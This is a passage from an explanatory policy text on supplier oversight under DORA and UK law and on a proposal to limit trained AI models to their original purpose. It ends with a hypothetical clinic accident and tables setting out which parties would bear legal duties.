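Financial regulators have gone further than others in dealing with shared suppliers, because one failure could affect many banks at once. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and other financial firms to keep a register of their technology services and consider whether they depend too much on suppliers that would be hard to replace. Their contracts must require suppliers to help after an incident and, for important functions, to give notice of developments that could affect the service, allow audits and support an orderly exit. DORA therefore gives the bank in the example many of the protections that the clinic has to negotiate.

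Supervisors collect the registers, so they can see how many financial firms rely on the same supplier. They can designate a supplier as critical and inspect it. They can also issue recommendations, but can't directly order the supplier to change its product. The supplier can reject a recommendation if it explains why. As a last resort, national authorities can make banks suspend the service.

The first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, had 19 companies. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell access to AI models, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The supervisors update the list every year, so a bank should check the current one. Oversight of the listed companies focuses more on matters such as security and outages than on whether a model suits a particular task. Model weights that a bank downloads and runs itself probably aren't a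 service under DORA, so the register could miss them.

In the United Kingdom, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 lets the Treasury designate a supplier if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Since January 2025, regulators' rules have required designated suppliers to test their resilience and report incidents. But the Treasury had not designated any suppliers by January 2026, as Parliament's Treasury Committee complained that month, so the rules did not cover any AI supplier at that point.

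Both regimes protect the financial system. A clinic that shares a supplier with a bank might benefit indirectly from better security, but nobody has to tell the clinic what the inspectors found. Health regulators could keep a similar register, which would show when hundreds of clinics use the same model for their inboxes.

### Limiting a model to its original purpose

Under the EU data protection principle of purpose limitation, an organisation that collects personal data for one purpose generally may not use it for an incompatible one, with exceptions such as scientific research. A trained model may no longer contain any personal data, in which case the principle doesn't restrict its reuse. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024), in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, regard this as a serious gap and propose extending the principle to trained models and anonymised datasets.

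Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier give the example of medical researchers who train a model to detect depression from speech. Psychiatric patients volunteer their recordings to help improve diagnosis. An employer could later use the model to screen job applicants. Something similar may already exist, since heise online's *AI models* mentions a company that offers software to recognise depressed applicants by their voices.

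In *KI-Regulierung durch Zweckbindung für Modelle* (2024), a German version of their argument, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier explain that the rule would require whoever builds a model to state its purposes in advance. These purposes would have to be compatible with those for which people gave the training data. The limits would apply for the model's whole life, including to later users.

One objection is that this would block useful reuse. Bank customers wrote their complaints to get their money back, so a clinic could hardly use a model trained on them, even if a local trial showed that it helped nurses and put no patient at risk. The problem would be worse for general-purpose models, because people wrote the training text for countless reasons and the supplier of a model meant to adapt to any task has no specific purpose to declare.

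Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's *New preprint* calls for restrictions proportionate to the possible damage to society, and for democratic control over which purposes count as beneficial. Lawmakers could, for example, allow medical reuse and ban reuse for screening job applicants. This would deal with clear cases but not with general-purpose models, unless the limits applied to each product built on them instead of to the base model. The proposal also leaves open who would approve a new purpose and how long a clinic would have to wait for approval.

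Purpose limitation works better against abuse than against accidents. Detecting depressed applicants would be objectionable however accurate the model was. But Epic's first sepsis model performed very differently from hospital to hospital although its purpose never changed, so a compatible purpose is no evidence that a component is safe. For safety, the most useful part of the proposal may be its simplest, the requirement that a statement of the original purpose stay with a component wherever it goes. If the sorter had come with the words "trained to sort a bank's complaints", the clinic and the benefits office would both have known what to ask.

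### Who would have had to prevent the clinic's accident

Suppose the clinic is in the EU. In September 2028 it stops using the firm's online service and hires a contractor, who downloads the sorter's published weights and tunes them on 3,000 of the clinic's messages. Nobody tells the firm. In March 2029, a patient writes in, apologising at length before mentioning that her arm feels odd. The sorter doesn't flag her message and, with two nurses ill that week, nobody reads it for three days. She has had a stroke and is permanently disabled.

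All the postponed rules are in force by then. Assuming that the sorter counts as high-risk, the instruments would ask the following:

| Instrument | Software firm | Contractor | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for the weights | Nothing | Follow its conditions | Follow its conditions |
| Contracts | Nothing, as it has no contract for these weights | Whatever it promised the clinic | Whatever it promised the contractor |
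| AI Act, general-purpose models | Nothing, if the sorter is too narrow | Nothing, as the tuning is far below one third | Nothing |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Help the new provider, unless it ruled out such uses | A provider's duties, if it supplied the system under its own name | A provider's duties, if it put the system into use under its own name; otherwise a user's duties, including oversight |
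| Product Liability Directive | Pay, if the original sorter was defective and supplied commercially | Pay, if its tuned version was defective | Perhaps pay as a manufacturer, if it had the product made for itself |
| DORA and the UK regime | Nothing for the clinic | Nothing | Nothing |
| Purpose limitation (only a proposal) | State the sorter's purpose | Not tune it for an incompatible one | Not use it for an incompatible one |

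The patient would have a fairly good claim against somebody. The clinic might also be liable for negligence under national law, since it left messages unread for three days. The division of duties before the accident is much less clear. Either the contractor or the clinic could be the provider, depending on whose name is on the system. If each assumes the other is the provider, nobody assesses the hazards. They should agree in writing which of them is the provider before the contractor downloads anything.

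Several useful tasks don't belong to anyone:

| Task | Who could do it | Who has to |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the firm that its sorter now works in a clinic | Contractor or clinic | Nobody |
| Tell the clinic that the bank's clerks read every message by the next day | Bank or firm | Nobody, unless this counts as a known limitation of the sorter |
| Find out whether the benefits office uses the same sorter | Firm or a regulator | Nobody |
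| Warn the benefits office after the accident | Clinic, contractor or firm | Nobody |
| Check whether both systems fail the same people | City or a regulator | Nobody |

The clerks' next-day rule is the hardest of these for a law to cover, because it concerns the bank rather than the firm's product.

Reporting rules help a little. The act or the rules for medical devices would require a report to the authorities after a serious accident with a high-risk system. The regulator could then warn other clinics, but it wouldn't know about the benefits office either. That office uses the sorter for another purpose and may have decided that its own system isn't high-risk.

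The easiest remedy, which needs no regulator, is for the contractor to describe the fault on the public page where it downloaded the weights, leaving out any details of the patient. The firm would probably see the notice, and so would anyone at the benefits office who checked the page.
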